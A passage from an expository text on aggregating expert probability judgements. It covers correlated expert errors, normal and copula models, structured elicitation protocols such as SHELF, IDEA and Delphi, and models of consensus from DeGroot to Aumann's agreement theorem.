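| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 9.0 | 0.8 |

With a correlation of 0.5, expert 2's forecast adds nothing. At 0.8, it has a negative weight, and the combined forecast is lower than either expert's. This follows from the assumptions that the two experts tend to err in the same direction and that expert 2's errors tend to be larger. If expert 2's forecast is well above expert 1's, the most likely explanation is that both are too high.

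An analyst would find it hard to report 9 to a client whose advisers said 10 and 13. The result also depends heavily on the correlation, which the analyst probably doesn't know to within 0.3. Winkler had already warned that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to dependence.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, used the normal model to measure what dependence costs. Suppose n experts are equally good, each with an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. By symmetry they all get the same weight. The variance of their average error is

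[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

Independent experts of the same quality would need to number k to bring the variance down to σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

| Experts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

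As the panel grows, k approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts provide less information than two independent ones. Averaging more experts reduces the error that differs between them but not the error they share. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising and looked for an intuitive explanation of why an additional correlated expert usually adds so little information.

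Correlations of this size are common. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. At a correlation of 0.82, any number of experts is worth at most 1.22 independent ones. In another study they describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60. But the formula requires the correlation between experts' errors, which can differ from the correlation between their forecasts. Two excellent forecasters will give similar forecasts simply because both are close to the truth.

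Averaging more people's judgements improves accuracy much more when their errors are independent. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts a 1924 experiment in which 200 people ranked ten items by weight. The individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the averaged ranking had a correlation of 0.94. Averaging helps less with professional economists' forecasts. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that the gains in accuracy diminish sharply as more of their forecasts are averaged, and showed that a model with equally correlated errors reproduces this pattern.

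Broomell and Budescu also modelled where the correlation comes from. In their model, the experts all see the same cues, such as medical tests or past sales, and each forms a weighted average of them with some random error. The experts agree more when the cues are correlated, when they weight the cues similarly and when they have less random error. The correlation between the cues was central. If every available test measures nearly the same thing, experts with different methods will reach similar answers.

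The choice of experts can therefore matter more than their number. Suppose a decision maker has one expert with an error variance of 1 and can add another. Adding an equally accurate colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first expert's would reduce the variance to 0.9. Adding an outsider whose errors are independent but typically twice as large would reduce it to 0.8.

### When the experts disagree sharply

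Clemen and Winkler's 1999 survey discusses a case in which the normal model gives an odd answer. One expert's distribution is centred on 2 and the other's on 10, both with a variance of 1. The model gives them equal weights and centres the combined distribution on 6. Its variance is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the experts' errors. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is about 0.71, and the decision maker is almost certain that the quantity is between 4 and 8. Yet 6 is four standard deviations from each expert's forecast, so both experts considered it extremely unlikely.

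The variance doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. Experts centred on 5.9 and 6.1 would have produced the same combined distribution. The model assumes that both experts have errors of about 1, and if that is true, a value near 6 is the least unlikely explanation of their forecasts. But the forecasts are so far apart that this assumption is hard to believe. If the errors are independent, the difference between the forecasts should have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a difference of 8 is nearly six standard deviations. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is eight standard deviations, because experts who share their errors should disagree less. A sensible decision maker would conclude that at least one expert had made a serious mistake.

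Winkler showed that allowing for uncertainty about the variances and correlations gives the combined distribution heavier tails but leaves its single peak in the same place. In 1983 Dennis Lindley described an alternative in which the experts' errors have heavy tails, so that each expert is occasionally very wrong. The combined distribution can then have two peaks. For example, if two experts forecast 2 and 10, and their errors are independent and follow t-distributions with five degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the peaks are at about 2.7 and 9.3, where the density is 2.6 times the density at 6. When the forecasts are close together, the same model gives one peak between them.

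Two peaks are appropriate because one of the experts is probably about right, but nobody knows which. A linear pool would also have two peaks, but only because it averages the two distributions, whereas Lindley's decision maker infers from the size of the disagreement that a large error has occurred.

### Copulas

The normal model describes each expert's accuracy and the dependence between experts in a single covariance matrix, and it assumes that every distribution is normal. Jouini and Clemen (1996), in *Copula models for aggregating expert opinions*, treated accuracy and dependence separately. The decision maker first describes each expert's bias and precision in a separate distribution, which may have any shape, and then describes the dependence between experts with a function called a copula. The copula describes how the experts' errors vary together when each error is expressed as a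 percentile, so it contains no information about the size of the errors.

The method starts from the experts' medians. The difference between the true value and an expert's median is that expert's error. In the simplest version, the decision maker accepts each expert's own distribution, shifted so that its median is zero, as the distribution of that error. The probability density of an expert's stated median, if the true value is x, is then the density f(x) that the expert gave to x. For two experts, the combined density at x is proportional to

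c(1 − F₁(x), 1 − F₂(x)) × f₁(x) × f₂(x),

where F₁(x) is the probability that expert 1 gives to values up to x, and c is the density of the copula. If the errors are independent, c is 1 everywhere and the result is the multiplicative pool. Positive dependence makes c larger where both experts would be wrong in the same direction. When two experts agree closely, this gives more weight to values far from their forecasts, so the combined distribution is wider than their product. As Mitchell shows, Winkler's model is the special case in which the experts' distributions and the copula are all normal.

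Jouini and Clemen recommended Frank's copula, which has only one parameter. Someone who knows the experts can set it by answering a question, which Save (2025) paraphrases in *Decoupled Copula Models*: if two experts give their medians for two quantities, what is the probability that both experts' errors are larger on the second quantity than on the first, or both smaller? An answer of 0.5 means no dependence, and higher answers mean positive dependence. Experiments in Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), *Assessing dependence*, suggest that people improve somewhat at such judgements with experience and training, and that asking in several ways and averaging the results can also help.

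A single parameter is convenient, but it requires every pair of experts to be equally dependent. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, applied the copula method to eight experts on atmospheric dispersion from a European and American nuclear safety study. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, so they used the average of about 0.55. They scored the result with the Classical Model's calibration measure, where higher is better and a score near zero means that the stated percentiles are almost certainly wrong. The copula method scored 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for a linear pool with equal weights. For five investment managers who forecast office rents, it scored 0.02, compared with 0.12 for the linear pool.

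In both cases the copula method gave a much narrower distribution than the linear pool. The method multiplies the experts' distributions together, and Kallen and Cooke had used these without correcting them for overconfidence. The comparison is therefore a poor test of Jouini and Clemen's separation, which allows an overconfident expert's distribution to be widened before it is combined with the others. Like other multiplicative rules, the method also gives zero probability to any value that a single expert considers impossible.

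Save tested a more general copula model that does learn such corrections from questions with known answers. In 47 studies with 548 questions, it was better calibrated than established methods, including the Classical Model, and about as good at prediction. But nearly all the improvement came from correcting the individual experts, and modelling their dependence added little. Dependence may still matter, because the correlations are very hard to estimate from these studies. A panel of eight experts has 28 pairs, and such studies usually have fewer than fifteen test questions. The copula can help more where longer records exist. Mitchell found that it improved on linear and logarithmic pools in forecasts of British inflation, where two forecasters depended on each other more in ordinary times than in extreme ones.

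### Advice for practice

In 1999, Clemen and Winkler suggested consulting about three to five experts who are as dissimilar as possible. The table of equivalent experts explains the small number. With a correlation of 0.5, going from one expert to three adds the equivalent of half an independent expert, and going from five to ten adds less than a sixth of one. It is better to spend the money on an expert from another discipline, or one who uses different data.

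Clemen and Winkler recommended a simple average when the decision maker knows little about the experts. The normal model supports equal weights here, since a decision maker who cannot tell the experts apart has to give them all the same variance and the same correlations. But it does not support averaging their distributions, because that average, the linear pool, widens as the forecasts diverge, while the normal model's combined distribution does not. For forecasts of 2 and 10, each with a variance of 1, both methods give a distribution centred on 6, but the linear pool has a variance of 17 and the normal model's is at most 1.

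Simple weights also have a statistical advantage, because every estimate of skill or correlation contains error. As *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* explains, these errors can make an elaborate combination worse than a simple one. Clemen disagreed with Roger Cooke, who developed the Classical Model, about whether past performance still provides good enough weights.

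Clemen and Winkler did not offer an all-purpose rule, and later work supports them. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) simulated situations in which different rules give exactly the right probability, then measured how much was lost by using the wrong one. For instance, averaging is right when one of several cases applies and each report is the probability in one of those cases. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the equal-weight linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools give 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63. Someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 would act under all three, so counting correct decisions could not show which rule was right. Someone who acts only above 0.6 would have to choose between the rules, because only the multiplicative pool would lead them to act.

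Clemen and Winkler returned to the subject in *Aggregating Probability Distributions*, which first appeared in 2007 and went online in 2012. The chapter covers models for combining distributions and the evidence on how well they perform. It includes forecasting techniques and scientific models as sources, alongside experts. The same mathematics applies to these, but an analyst also has to consider dependence between people and models. For example, an expert who has read a climate model's output before giving a probability is not independent of the model.

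## How experts pool by interacting: open discussion and structured protocols

Clemen and Winkler's models require someone to state how accurate each expert is and how closely the experts' errors are related. Behavioural aggregation leaves both questions to the experts. The main procedures differ in how much the experts learn about one another and in who produces the final number:

| Procedure | What the experts see | Anonymous? | Consensus required? | Source of the final number |
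|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Everything anyone says | No | Usually | The group agrees on it |
| Decision conferencing | The discussion and a shared computer model | No | Enough to act on | The model, using inputs the group agrees on |
| Kaplan's method | All the evidence | No | Yes, on the evidence | An analyst proposes it and the experts accept it |
| SHELF | Everyone's first judgments, then a discussion | Only in the written record | Yes, on what an impartial observer would think | The group agrees on it |
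| Nominal Group Technique | Everyone's first estimates, then a discussion | Only the revised estimates | No | An average of the revised estimates |
| IDEA | First estimates under codenames, then a discussion | Only the estimates | No | An average of the second estimates |
| Delphi | A summary of answers and often reasons | Yes | Not usually | The median or average of the last round |

In the procedures at the top of the table, the group itself chooses the final estimate. In those at the bottom, the experts only exchange information, and the organisers combine their private estimates by a fixed rule. The Nominal Group Technique, IDEA and Delphi are therefore mixed procedures.

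### Groups that name the number

In an open discussion, the experts talk until they agree on a probability or the chair proposes one that nobody opposes. There is usually no record of each expert's initial view, so nobody can check afterwards whether the arguments changed anyone's mind or the group kept the first number it heard.

Decision conferencing, which the decision analyst Lawrence Phillips helped to develop, adds some structure. The people responsible for a decision meet the experts, often for two or three days, with a facilitator who runs the discussion but stays neutral about its content. An analyst builds a computer model of the problem while they talk. If a company is deciding whether to develop a drug, for example, the group agrees on the chance that the drug will pass each trial, and the model calculates what this implies for profits. Members who find the result implausible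 can then question the inputs.

The risk analyst Stan Kaplan proposed asking experts for their evidence instead of their opinions. As Clemen and Winkler describe the method, a facilitator leads a discussion until the experts agree on the relevant evidence. The analyst then proposes a distribution based on that evidence and asks the experts to accept it. This would solve Clemen's problem of the two doctors whose records overlap, because they could compare their records and count each patient once.

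Kaplan (2000), in *Letter to the Editor, Combining Probability Distributions from Experts in Risk Analysis*, conceded that the original 1992 paper had left part of the process fuzzy. A difficulty with any such method is that people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about how strongly it supports a conclusion, and so about the conclusion's probability.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) begins with private judgments and ends with a group judgment. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a workshop in which five health experts considered how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. In SHELF, the organisers first compile a dossier of evidence, which the experts can add to, and the experts agree on exactly what quantity they are judging. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible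 values, a median, and the quartiles, which together with the median divide the possible values into four equally likely ranges. The facilitator reveals everyone's judgments and asks the experts to explain their differences.

The experts then have to agree on what a rational impartial observer, known as RIO, might believe after seeing their judgments and hearing the discussion, though their own beliefs may still differ. The facilitator may name three values and ask for RIO's probability that the quantity exceeds each one. O'Hagan recommends changing the type of question at this stage, because experts who have already stated their medians tend to haggle over a compromise median for RIO. Software fits a distribution to the answers, and the experts approve it or revise their judgments.

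O'Hagan reports that experts who take RIO's perspective have always reached agreement, although their own opinions still differ afterwards. According to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, later descriptions of SHELF use an average if the experts fail to agree. RIO also lets O'Hagan answer the objection that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, since it is at least an imaginary person's belief. RIO resembles the supra-Bayesian observer, but nobody specifies RIO's likelihoods. The experts estimate RIO's conclusion directly, and someone who dominated the discussion may also dominate that estimate.

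In the health workshop, the group decided that RIO would give a probability of 0.2 to an increase of more than 4%. Four of the five experts had individually given it at least 0.25. O'Hagan says the experts had reasons for keeping the lower figure, but these are missing from the written record, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure was justified.

### Groups whose estimates are averaged

The Nominal Group Technique, which the management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced in 1971, is so called because members work alone for part of the time and so are a group in name only. To estimate a probability, each expert first writes one down in silence. They then present their estimates in turn, discuss them with a facilitator, and revise them privately. The organisers average the revised estimates.

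IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, trace it to requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity. Before the first round, experts may consult any source or person except one another. For a quantity, each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. For the probability of a single event, they give only the lowest, highest and best figures.

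The analyst then stretches or shrinks the intervals so that all have the same confidence level, often 80%. Suppose an expert gives 10 to 40 with a best guess of 20 and is 50% sure. The analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/50, so the interval becomes 4 to 52. The experts see a graph of everyone's estimates under codenames and discuss it in person, by telephone or by email. The facilitator asks, for instance, what could make the answer unusually high. Each expert then makes a second private estimate.

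Averaging the experts' best guesses for the probability of a single event gives the linear pool. For quantities, Hemming and colleagues usually average the ends of the experts' intervals, which is a different rule. If one expert's interval is 0 to 10 and another's is 20 to 30, the group's interval is 10 to 20, although both experts thought those values unlikely. A linear pool of their distributions would put most of the probability on the two original ranges. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge evidence that averaging distributions works better, but prefer their method for its simplicity.

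Delphi allows the least contact. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, listed its basic features as anonymous opinions, controlled feedback over several rounds, and a group opinion expressed as a statistic. Khodyakov (2023) gives much the same list. Suppose five experts put the probability of a water shortage at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The organisers report the median of 0.3 and ask the expert who said 0.8 for a reason. The expert writes that a reservoir will be closed for repairs, which the others did not know. In the second round the answers are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, and the organisers report the new median of 0.6.

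Some organisers continue until the experts reach a consensus, but consensus has no standard definition. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, found thresholds ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) avoids the problem with a version in which experts report whole distributions for a fixed number of rounds and the organisers then pool them. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which three melanoma experts used this version to estimate how often the cancer spreads to the brain. The experts saw one another's anonymous judgments and reasons after the first round, and the organisers averaged their second-round distributions.

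### Why interaction might help, and how it can fail

The case for letting experts interact has five premises: the experts have different information, they can convey it, better arguments gain influence, the group discounts redundant information, and discussion clears up misunderstandings of the question. If all five hold, the joint opinion can reflect everything the experts know. A fixed rule can achieve this only under strong assumptions about the evidence behind the experts' reports. But any of the premises can fail, and many features of structured protocols are meant to guard against this.

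Experts usually have different information, but groups tend to talk about what their members already have in common. Suppose each of four experts has a 30% chance of mentioning any relevant fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows, the kind that makes a meeting worthwhile, has a 30% chance. The Nominal Group Technique gives everyone a chance to speak by having them present their estimates in turn, and SHELF provides much of the evidence in a dossier before the meeting.

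However, experts who have all read the same dossier no longer make independent first judgments. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding background information back until the discussion, so that experts begin with their own sources and don't anchor on the numbers supplied. O'Hagan worries instead that experts will rely on whatever comes to mind most easily unless all the evidence is in front of them. An organiser who expects to average the final estimates has more reason to keep them independent than one who wants the group to agree.

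Experts also need to be able to convey what they know. A geologist may distrust a slope after decades of fieldwork but be unable to explain why, so colleagues learn only that the geologist's probability is high. When people see numbers without reasons, they may move towards the majority to avoid standing out. In the water example, the expert who said 0.8 might have seen the median of 0.3 and dropped to 0.4 without mentioning the reservoir, which was the most important fact. The answers would have become more similar, but the median would have stayed at 0.3.

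This is conformity, and one precaution is to ask experts for reasons as well as numbers. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, note growing evidence that Delphi feedback must include reasons to improve judgments. They also explain that IDEA keeps the second estimate anonymous, even if the discussion is not, so that experts can abandon a number they defended in front of colleagues without embarrassment, or report a dissenting view they kept quiet about under pressure.

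Dominance, in which a member's influence exceeds what their knowledge justifies, can keep better arguments from gaining influence. The people who talk most tend to have the greatest effect on a group's opinion, whether or not they are the most competent. Junior experts may also defer to senior ones. Delphi's anonymity is the most thorough protection, since nobody can defer to a person they can't identify, but it also hides useful information. If one member has spent twenty years on the problem and the others have read a single article about it, the others would be right to give that member's opinion more weight.

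SHELF relies instead on the choice of experts and on the facilitator. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another participant, and suggests that an eminent expert with fixed opinions should send them in writing. During the meeting, the facilitator draws out quiet members and restrains talkative ones, so O'Hagan says that SHELF needs a facilitator with experience of the method. But according to SHELF's website, an untrained facilitator who follows the documentation carefully should be able to do a competent job. Hanea, Hemming and Nane knew of no study that had measured how facilitators affect such groups.

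To discount redundant information, experts must notice when several of them rely on the same evidence. Otherwise they may treat each repetition of an argument as further support. This can contribute to group polarization, a group's tendency to move further in the direction it already favoured. Suppose four engineers each give a 0.7 probability that a project will be late, all because of the same delayed steel delivery. After hearing about the delivery from three colleagues, they may all say 0.85, although they have learned nothing new.

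A shift of this kind isn't always a mistake. If each engineer had moved from 0.5 to 0.7 because of a different piece of evidence, and the four pieces were independent, combining them would justify a probability of 0.97. We can distinguish polarization from learning only if we know what the engineers told each other. Kaplan's list of evidence makes repetition easy to see, and O'Hagan's checklist for facilitators includes a reminder that an argument isn't twice as valid because two people make it. Discussion can also create redundancy, because experts who have persuaded one another tend to make the same errors afterwards. An average of their second estimates may therefore contain fewer independent opinions than an average of their first.

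A group that weighs its evidence well may still become overconfident because it has to agree. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for cases in which the desire for agreement stops members from examining alternatives. O'Hagan applies it to groups that discuss only ideas everyone will accept and so settle on too narrow a distribution. SHELF's private first round lets the facilitator check for groupthink, which may be the cause if the group's distribution is narrower than the spread of the experts' initial opinions and nothing in the discussion explains why.

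IDEA and most versions of Delphi avoid this pressure by not requiring agreement. In both SHELF and IDEA, experts also give extreme values before a median or best guess, which encourages them to consider how they might be wrong. Soares and colleagues suggest that procedures aimed at consensus are less suitable for deciding whether to commission more research, since they may hide the disagreement that would make the research valuable. For rare diseases, where each expert knows little, they think discussion aimed at consensus may be worth the risk.

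### When experts answer different questions

Suppose a town council asks two hydrologists for the probability that the river will flood next year. One says 0.6 and the other says 0.1. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.35 and the logarithmic pool is 0.29. The multiplicative pool is 0.14.

The hydrologists then compare their reasoning. The one who said 0.6 was thinking of water covering the meadows, and the one who said 0.1 was thinking of water entering houses. They agree that the river has a 0.6 chance of covering the meadows and that one such flood in six reaches the houses. The council wanted to know about houses, so the answer is 0.1.

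No pooling function could have detected this misreading, because two hydrologists who both had houses in mind and really disagreed could also have reported 0.6 and 0.1. In that case, the council would have had no reason to adopt the lower figure. A Bayesian decision maker could allow for a misreading in the likelihood, but would have to think of it beforehand and still wouldn't know whether it had happened. The hydrologists could find out in a minute by asking each other what they meant.

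Such misunderstandings occur even when the organisers are careful. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The agencies that collected the relevant data had checked the wording, but two questions were still ambiguous, which seems to have caused wide variation in the first answers. The facilitator clarified both questions before the second round. For another question, participants estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would see per two-minute tow behind a boat at a particular reef. During the discussion, one participant corrected their estimate from 60 to 0.6, and another lowered theirs after realising they had mistaken the reef's location.

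The practical guide to IDEA shows how much one such answer can matter. In one group, all but one participant put the number of starfish at 0.5 or lower, yet the average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. The median would also have limited the effect of the extreme answer, but it would have done so even if that participant had been the only one who knew about an outbreak.

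Clearer wording and training can prevent some misunderstandings before experts give estimates, but others become visible only when experts compare their answers and reasons. The limited contact in Delphi makes these harder to detect. O'Hagan reports that when EFSA first tried its version of Delphi, the experts received detailed instructions by email, and their answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

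## Mathematical models of experts who exchange opinions

Mathematical models of interaction use assumptions about the experts, such as how they respond to one another or what they believed before they saw any evidence, to derive the opinions they will hold after talking. These assumptions play the same role as the axioms in earlier sections, which are requirements for a formula. Anyone who trusts a panel's joint opinion because its members have talked is relying on similar assumptions.

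### Repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model in which each expert repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions. In the running example, the experts start by giving A probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose expert 1 puts a weight of 0.7 on their own view and 0.3 on expert 2's, while expert 2 puts 0.4 on expert 1's view and 0.6 on their own. After one round, expert 1 has 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and expert 2 has 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. They then average again, with the same weights:

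| Round | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.408 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.011 |
| Limit | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0 |

We can find the limit from a weighted average of the two opinions that stays the same from round to round. If its weights are q₁ and q₂, then after one round expert 1's previous opinion has weight 0.7q₁ + 0.4q₂ in the average. This must equal q₁, so 0.3q₁ = 0.4q₂, and since the weights sum to 1, they are 4/7 and 3/7. The average starts at 4/7 × 0.6 + 3/7 × 0.2 = 3/7, or about 0.43, and the experts' opinions must converge to this value because the average never changes.

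The consensus is therefore a linear pool, although nobody chose its weights. Expert 1 has more influence because expert 2 gives more weight to expert 1's opinion than expert 1 gives to expert 2's. If the experts use the same weights for every outcome, they end with the distribution (0.429, 0.3, 0.271).

The experts don't always converge. In a counterexample from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, one person gives equal weight to two colleagues and none to their own opinion, while the colleagues give all their weight to that person. If the first person starts at 0.6 and the colleagues at 0.2, the two sides swap opinions in every round. Two groups that ignore each other can also settle on different answers.

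According to the mathematician Ulrich Krause, experts are guaranteed to reach a consensus if, after some number of rounds, every expert's original opinion has influenced every other expert. A weaker condition is enough, which is that after some number of rounds, any two experts have both been influenced by the same person's original opinion. If expert 1 listened to nobody, the weaker condition would still hold and both experts would end at 0.6, but this consensus would be a dictatorship because expert 1 alone would determine it.

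None of these conditions involves evidence, so they can't guarantee that the consensus is accurate. The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson showed in 2010 that a large group of this kind approaches the truth only if nobody keeps a disproportionate influence. Suppose 100 experts each give half their weight to themselves and half to a famous columnist, who gives half to their own view and spreads the rest equally over the experts. The columnist ends up with half the influence. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, the consensus is only as accurate as the average of about four independent people, and adding more experts would barely improve it.

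### Is such a consensus rational?

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued in the early 1980s that people ought to reach a consensus by repeatedly taking weighted averages of their opinions. They interpreted the weights as respect, and argued that someone who gives a colleague's judgement some weight but refuses to move towards it acts as if the colleague deserved none. After one round of averaging, the members still disagree and still respect each other, so the same argument applies to each further round until they agree. Lehrer, in *Consensus in art and science*, summarises the result as probabilities converging through weights of respect, provided that the members of the community are suitably connected.

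The argument for the first round is much stronger than for later rounds. In the example, once the experts have heard each other, both know that the original opinions were 0.6 and 0.2, and no more evidence arrives. Yet expert 1 moves again, towards expert 2's revised opinion of 0.36, which already gives 40% weight to expert 1's original opinion. Lehrer and Wagner's more general model allows the weights to change between rounds, for example to reflect how well each member judges the others' expertise. Those judgements would be new information, but few people could quantify them.

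Repeated averaging also ignores why people hold their opinions. Two weather forecasters with separate evidence who both give rain a probability of 0.8 will stay at 0.8, although in the earlier example it rained on 94% of such days. If a discussion ends in disagreement, the members may have good reason to leave the question open until they learn more.

Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, conclude that such models have trouble justifying a consensus about unknown facts but hold considerable promise for other disagreements. This seems right. When a committee divides a budget, for example, there may be no correct answer, and the members may want only a procedure that reflects mutual respect.

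### Why Bayesians with the same prior must agree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, instead assumed that two experts update by Bayes' rule from a common prior. He proved that if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, these probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both experts know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The experts may have completely different evidence and need not reveal any of it.

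The proof starts with all the situations that are compatible with what is common knowledge. Expert 1's possible evidence divides them into groups, and expert 1's probability for the event must be q₁ in every group, because that value is common knowledge. The event's probability over all the situations is an average of its probabilities in the groups, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning with expert 2's evidence gives q₂. Because the experts share a prior, these two overall probabilities are the same, so q₁ = q₂.

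Two experts can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, retold here with cards, one of four equally likely cards numbered 1 to 4 is drawn, and the experts judge the probability that it is 1 or 4. Expert 1 learns whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Expert 2 learns only whether it is card 4. If the card is 1, expert 1 gives a probability of 1/2 and expert 2 gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but expert 2 thinks the card might be 3, in which case expert 1 would not know expert 2's probability.

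They can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities:

1. Expert 1 says 1/2. Expert 2 learns nothing, because expert 1 would have said 1/2 with either pair.
2. Expert 2 says 1/3. This rules out card 4, since expert 2 would have been certain of the event if the card were 4.
3. Expert 1 says 1/2 again. With the upper pair, expert 1 would now know that the card was 3 and would have said 0, so expert 2 can rule out card 3.
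4. Expert 2 says 1/2.

Expert 1 never changed their mind, but hearing them repeat the same number still gave expert 2 new information. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this process always ends in agreement after finitely many steps if each expert's evidence can take only finitely many forms. The experts may repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any finite number of steps before they suddenly agree.

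Suppose Bob gives a 5% chance to useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice replies that it is 90%. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) shows that if they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else Bob knows. This is very different from averaging, in which Bob would always move a fixed fraction of the way, such as 40%, towards Alice's view.

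In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that any finite sequence of alternating opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians, as long as neither contradicts a claim of certainty. For example, the two might alternately say 1/4 four times and then both jump to 3/4. A record of the experts' numbers therefore can't show whether they responded rationally to each other.

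### The common prior

People often know each other's opinions and still disagree. Aumann admits that this might count against the common prior, but also suggests that people may not trust each other to reason without systematic bias. In the running example, the two experts still disagreed after both had seen the positive test. If they started with different priors and no private evidence, announcing their probabilities would not help them agree, because neither would have anything to learn from the other.

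Aumann thinks much of the literature on reaching agreement, including work on DeGroot's model and Delphi, implicitly assumes a common prior. Reconciling opinions makes sense if people are indirectly exchanging information, but not if their differences are "innate". Aaronson replies that any difference in priors must have a cause, such as a different teacher or different genes, and asks why people should favour their own prior if they could easily have had another. His argument is a reason to be less attached to one's prior, but it doesn't give two experts a common prior to use in a meeting.

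Experts with a common prior also need to know what kinds of evidence the others might have. In another of Aumann's examples, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once; one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they announce these probabilities, each knows what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

But three heads in four tosses would also have given 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other has made, each also needs a prior over that number, and they may have to exchange opinions several times. The theorem still guarantees eventual agreement, but the calculation soon becomes harder than describing the tosses would have been.

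### Two coins

Experts who exchange only their probabilities can agree on one that reflects none of their information. Suppose two fair coins land heads, and two people each see a different one. Both want the probability that the coins match. Each says 0.5 and knows that the other must also say 0.5, so neither has a reason to revise, although together they know that the coins match.

If either says "mine is heads", the other knows the answer. They learn nothing by exchanging their probabilities of a match, however often they do it. Pooling these probabilities doesn't help either, since the linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools of 0.5 and 0.5 are all 0.5.

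The people could solve the problem by reporting a probability for each of the four combinations of coins. One would give 0.5 each to heads–heads and heads–tails, and the other 0.5 each to heads–heads and tails–heads. Only heads–heads has a positive probability in both reports, so a logarithmic or multiplicative pool that allowed zeros would give it a probability of 1. This works because the longer reports reveal which side each person saw. A linear pool would still give a match a probability of only 0.5.

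Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognised in 1982 that people could agree on a different probability from the one they would hold after sharing their evidence, but they also proved that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. For example, two people might each see one of two coins and state the probability that the coins match. If each coin lands heads with probability 0.51, someone who has seen heads says 0.51 and someone who has seen tails says 0.49, so the announcement reveals the coin. This result is of little practical help, because both people would say 0.5 if they rounded to the nearest 10%, and few experts can give probabilities precise enough for others to work out their evidence.

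Announcing opinions can help even when they are already equal. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, though at first nobody knows which side. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one of the flips at random, without knowing which one the other saw. If both saw heads, each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When one announces this, the other moves to 94%, because they may have seen different flips. To learn whether their evidence overlaps, they would have to say which flips they saw. The right answer is 90% if they saw the same flip and 99% if they saw different ones.

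### How long agreement takes, and when it is accurate

Aaronson mainly asked whether Bayesian agreement might take impractically long. Two people can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging a number of messages at most proportional to 1/(δε²). Surprisingly, this bound does not depend on how much they know, and messages of two bits each are enough.

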